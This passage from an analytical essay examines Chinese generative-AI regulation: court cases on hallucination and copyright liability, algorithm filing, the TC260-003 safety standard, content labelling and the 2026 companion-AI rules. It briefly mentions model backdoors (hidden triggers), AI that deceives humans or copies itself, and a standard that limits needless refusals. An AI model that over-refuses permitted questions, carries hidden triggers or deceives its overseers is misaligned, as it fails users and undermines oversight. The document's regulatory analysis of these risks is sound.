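- **Warnings.** Providers must tell users prominently that the content comes from an AI and may be wrong, and must give specific warnings on professional questions that affect personal safety or property.
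- **Technical reliability.** Providers must use the industry's standard methods and reach the average level of the market. Services in medicine, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must do more.

The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It had completed the required security filings and produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court found no fault. It also found no actual harm because, according to Sixth Tone, the false information had not affected the man's later decisions.

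The ruling addresses part of Zou and Zhang's criticism. The administrative rules contain no provisions on compensation, but the court used them to decide what a careful provider would do. Cheng would formalise this link by treating a breach of a legal duty as negligence, though a court could still find a compliant provider negligent. The Hangzhou result resembles a safe harbour, except that the provider learned only after being sued that its precautions were sufficient.

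Article 9 still has force after the ruling, since a regulator can penalise a provider for illegal output without showing that anyone suffered a loss. Liang summarises the courts' direction as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy", which fairly describes how the two kinds of responsibility fit together so far.

### Ultraman and the harder cases

An earlier case from the same court concerned Ultraman, the Japanese superhero. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the defendant ran a platform where users could train and share LoRA models, small add-ons that steer an image generator towards a particular subject. Some of these models reliably produced pictures of Ultraman, and the platform promoted them on its homepage. In September 2024 the court held the platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan, a tenth of what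 the claimant had sought. An appeal court upheld the judgment that December.

The platform argued that it was only a technical intermediary and qualified for a safe harbour. The court rejected this because the platform profited from the service, the infringement was obvious, and the platform had done little to prevent it before the lawsuit. But the court did not treat the platform as the direct infringer. Although Article 9 had been in effect for more than a year, the court applied the older test of whether a platform should have known what its users were doing. The facts favoured that approach, since users had supplied the pictures and trained the add-ons. Even so, the case is good evidence that being a content producer in administrative law does not automatically make a company the direct infringer in a civil case.

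Both cases suggest that civil liability depends on fault, though Chinese judgments do not ordinarily bind other courts. Both judgments leave largely unresolved how liability is divided among developers, platforms and users, as Hogan Lovells notes of the Ultraman judgment. The hallucination case was easy to decide because the man had lost nothing. King & Wood Mallesons' lawyers ask what additional precautions a provider would need to take if false output led to psychological harm or death, especially among children, the elderly or mentally vulnerable people.

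The restaurant owner would be a difficult case too. Much of the provider's defence in Hangzhou rested on warnings to users, and the owner may never have opened the app. Compensation might also be small. In a 2025 article on damages, *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, Xu Wei argues that awards should be modest because providers are typically only negligent and few people see any one answer. Xu would usually exclude compensation for emotional harm but have the provider send a correction to the users who saw the claim.

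Proving fault may be harder than proving harm because the evidence is inside the provider's systems. Yang and colleagues propose that providers keep records of prompts and outputs and disclose them in a dispute, and that courts be allowed to presume fault if a provider refuses.

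## Filing, labelling and which risks come first

The regulator already has some of the evidence an injured person would need, because Article 17 requires security assessments and algorithm filings from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (AGORA's translation). Zou and Zhang treat filing, like the labels required by Article 12, as a transparency tool meant to help regulators foresee and control risks.

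### Who has to file, and when

The CAC defined the public opinion test in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, in rules that appear in English in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). The definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-apps, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could incite people to take part in particular activities. Zou and Zhang write that the companies filing under this test are typically the larger social media platforms, but the definition has no minimum size.

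A chatbot that talks to one person at a time doesn't obviously run a forum or mobilise anybody. But Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao advise companies to read the test broadly, because in their experience any service that supplies information to the public may meet it. On that reading, even the trip-planning tool that Abiri and Huang thought might be exempt would probably have to file.

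The procedure combines the 2018 rules with the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which expressly include generative ones. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) gives the filing steps in English:

1. Before launch, the provider assesses the security of its service, or hires someone to do so, and sends the report to the local internet regulator and the police.
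2. Within ten working days of launch, it files its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to publish.
3. The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to check that the materials are complete, issue a filing number and publish the entry.
4. The provider displays the number on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.
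5. It reports any change to the filed information within ten working days, and cancels the filing within twenty working days of closing the service.

Zou and Zhang give the time limit for changes as ten days, but the official Chinese text specifies ten working days, so a provider normally has two weeks.

The 2018 rules require the provider to carry out a new assessment before it introduces technology that greatly changes the service's influence on public opinion. It must also submit one within 30 working days if its user base grows enough to have that effect, if illegal or harmful content spreads despite its safeguards, or if the authorities demand one in writing. The assessment covers staffing, identity checks, user logs, complaints, the blocking of harmful content, and arrangements for helping the police and national security bodies. These items concern the provider's ability to control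 and trace what people say, and have little to do with how capable a model is.

Under the 2021 rules, a provider that fails to file faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct this or if the case is serious. Losing access to customers may matter more, because the deep synthesis rules require app stores to check whether deep synthesis services have completed their assessments and filings. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering services related to ChatGPT, according to Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan of the law firm Han Kun. The store told developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

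Algorithm filing is formally a notification. Companies file after launch, and the 2021 rules let the authorities refuse a filing only when materials are missing. Local practice has added a step closer to a permit. A filing guide from the Guangzhou city government describes a separate "large model filing" for putting a generative service online, which the provincial office forwards to the national CAC. A company that calls an already filed model through an API registers its service instead. Article 17 names neither procedure. The two procedures distinguish model developers from downstream companies, as Zou and Zhang wanted the Interim Measures to do, but only for administrative purposes, not for liability.

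The CAC publishes filing results in batches. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 new services in the March 2026 announcement. The May announcement added 72 services and 49 registered applications. The two batches total 120 newly filed services, so the requirement applies well beyond a handful of large platforms.

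### A voluntary standard with pass marks

The content of the assessment comes largely from a technical document known as TC260-003, after the national cybersecurity standards committee that issued it. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) asks providers to assess themselves against its clauses and submit the report when they file. The Chinese original sets these pass marks:

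| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, with keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions each by hand, keyword and classifier | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
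| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test prevents a chatbot from passing by declining every sensitive question. The questions the chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes.

Providers must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or adverse material, as defined in the 2020 content rules. They must also act against users who enter three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day, for example by suspending them. Companies that build on someone else's foundation model must use one that its developer has filed.

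Zou and Zhang call TC260-003 mandatory, which is legally incorrect. The document describes itself as a reference for regulators, and Jia Kai, a public affairs scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who is listed as a drafter, writes that it has no mandatory force. The document also lets a provider report that it fails a clause, if it explains why, and offer an equally effective alternative or a plan for complying. But the mistake is small in practice, because a company that ignores the document will struggle to produce the report it is supposed to submit with its filing.

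Zou and Zhang expected standards of this kind to become more important, and noted that regulators use voluntary ones to try out requirements before making them binding. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China turned TC260-003 into a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which has been in force since 1 November 2025 but is still voluntary. A seller's catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025*, lists it as "recommended". The new text keeps the 90% pass mark for answers and adds regular checks for backdoors, meaning hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The detailed assessment methods are now in an appendix for reference. In an introduction to its translation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable,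 given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they release models.

### Visible and hidden labels

Labelling rules became much stricter. Article 12 of the Interim Measures refers providers to the deep synthesis rules, which AGORA reproduces as the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Article 16 of those rules requires a mark that doesn't interfere with use of the content, and Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where a service might confuse or mislead the public.

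Zou and Zhang object that nothing defines confusion, and that a broad reading could affect everyday uses of generative AI. They are right that the definition is missing, but they omit the list that accompanies the phrase. It names chat and writing services that imitate people, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, and realistic virtual scenes. It ends with any other service that generates or significantly alters content, so it excludes very little. It remains unclear whether a listed service always needs a visible label or only when somebody might be misled. An obviously unreal cartoon would need a label on the first reading but perhaps not on the second.

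In August 2023 TC260 issued voluntary guidance on both kinds of label. The CAC published drafts of a binding rule and a mandatory standard in September 2024, a few weeks before the journal accepted Zou and Zhang's article, so they could already see where the policy was going. SESEC dates the final standard, GB 45438-2025, to 28 February 2025. The final rule, the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), followed on 7 March and took effect on 1 September.

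The 2025 rules say where a visible label must go in text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, which Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates as descriptive data embedded in the file. It records that the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. Platforms must check uploads for this label and warn viewers accordingly:

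- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform says that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it says that it suspects as much.

The new rules do not settle the question of confusion, because the duty to add visible labels still depends on the same article of the deep synthesis rules. They also let a provider give a user a copy without a visible label on request, as long as the service agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps logs for at least six months.

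Zou and Zhang pointed out in 2024 that users' only labelling duty was not to tamper with the labels. Users who post AI-generated content must now declare it and use the platform's labelling function, which is a modest example of the shared responsibility Zou and Zhang recommended. Providers must include labelling materials when they file an algorithm or go through a security assessment.

### Influence over opinion as the measure of risk

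Zou and Zhang argue that concern about information content security runs through all of China's AI rules. The filing test is strong evidence for this. A lab with the country's most capable model doesn't have to file as long as the public can't use it, but a company that offers the public a much weaker chatbot probably does. The EU's tier for systemic-risk models instead depends on what a model can do.

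TC260-003 sets similar priorities. Of the 31 risks it lists, eight concern violations of socialist core values, from subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest are five kinds of commercial wrongdoing, seven infringements of other people's rights, and two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medicine. The document recommends at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks in the two largest groups and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums add up to 850 questions on political, moral and discriminatory content and 280 on everything else. The lists of banned keywords and of questions to refuse only need to cover the same 17 risks.

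The document covers dangerous capabilities in one sentence, which tells providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The drafters evidently knew about these dangers in early 2024, but they did not set a pass mark for any of them or name them in the list of 31 risks.

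But a common thread need not be the main purpose of every rule. "Content" in TC260-003 includes copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets and invasions of privacy, which most governments regulate. The 2021 protections for delivery workers and shoppers have little to do with public opinion.

Zou and Zhang also cite a passage on false information, privacy and "ideological security" from the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 issued in September 2024. The passage confirms that content is among the official concerns, but its position as item (a) in one subsection is little evidence of its priority. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* links to a newer version from September 2025, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, so the 2024 text is weak evidence for current priorities.

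### Newer policy and other kinds of harm

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, keeps the existing tools and describes risk more generally. According to the newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the plan calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and for risk management over the whole life of an AI system, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Its only specific examples of dangers are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Employment appears repeatedly as a separate concern. Deepfakes are clearly a content risk, data abuse and privacy breaches are only loosely related to content, and employment is unrelated to it.

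A clearer change came with the rules on human-like AI services, which five agencies published on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that simulate a personality in order to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets them out article by article. The familiar list of banned political content is there, now with "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. But most of the new duties concern what a relationship with a machine may do to a person:

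- Providers may not encourage self-harm, manipulate users emotionally or induce dependency.
- They may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member.
- They must remind users who show signs of addiction how long they have been talking, after every two hours of continuous use.
- If a user's life appears to be in danger, they must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The conditions that require a safety assessment also differ. Providers need one before launching any such service, and another when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Neither condition depends on influence over public opinion, so a companion app with no political content still has to comply.

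The ethics rules that CMS describes show a similar mixture. They single out systems that can mobilise the public or guide "social consciousness", systems that strongly affect people's emotions or health, and highly autonomous systems that make safety-critical decisions. Zou and Zhang's claim therefore describes the rules of 2021 to 2024 well. Providers must still control content to offer AI to the Chinese public, but most of the rules regulators are now adding have other purposes.

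### The general law that has not arrived

Zou and Zhang wanted a general AI law to sort out the overlaps, clarify what filing means for liability, and define who is liable for what. The State Council had put such a law on its legislative plan in June 2023, but Zou and Zhang thought it might take several years. CMS reports that no official draft had appeared by December 2025.

Early signals in 2026 about a comprehensive AI law were mixed. In March, *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* said that such a law did not look imminent and that legislators would probably keep adding AI provisions to existing statutes, as they had with the Cybersecurity Law. In May, the State Council included faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation in its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Phoebe Zhang notes in the South China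 Morning Post report *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean* that the previous year's plan had promised only to promote legislative work on AI development. On 3 November, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission again promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" law. Caixin reported this the next day and noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

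None of the three requests has been met, and the overlap has grown. Latham & Watkins warn that companion services must follow the new rules on top of the 2021, 2022 and 2023 ones. The general law may not reverse this, because the official also promised separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. It could become a common framework above the vertical rules and leave many of those separate rules in place.

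Another open question, raised by Zou and Zhang, is whether registration is a precondition for liability or a basis for assigning it afterwards. Liu Tianlong, a law student at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, wrote in 2025 that the legal nature of filing was still in dispute. He argued for treating it as an administrative fact, roughly a record that does not itself create rights or duties. In practice, filing already has consequences before and after something goes wrong. A company can be fined for not filing, and the provider in the Hangzhou hallucination case relied partly on its completed filings to show it had taken care. Legislators drafting a general law would still have to decide how much protection a filing gives, especially when the regulator has checked only that the paperwork is complete.

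### What other countries could borrow

Zou and Zhang agree with Sheehan that governments with very different political systems can learn from China's rules. They particularly recommend algorithm disclosure, labels on AI-generated content, and technical standards. They think the vertical approach could work elsewhere, but they doubt that the model as a whole would suit countries with more open information environments.

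Labelling looks the easiest to adopt. The EU already requires some of it, and the Chinese system of metadata plus platform checks doesn't depend on censorship. But it puts privacy at risk, since a reference number in each file, combined with a provider's logs, could help the authorities trace content to the person who made it.

Other countries could also use a registry, but a democratic government would have good reason to reject the public opinion test as the condition for entry. It could use a model's capabilities or number of users instead, as the 2026 companion rules partly do. Other countries could also adapt TC260-003. Its method of fixed question banks, minimum samples and a limit on needless refusals would work just as well for questions about malware or biological weapons, which the Chinese document mentions but includes no test for.
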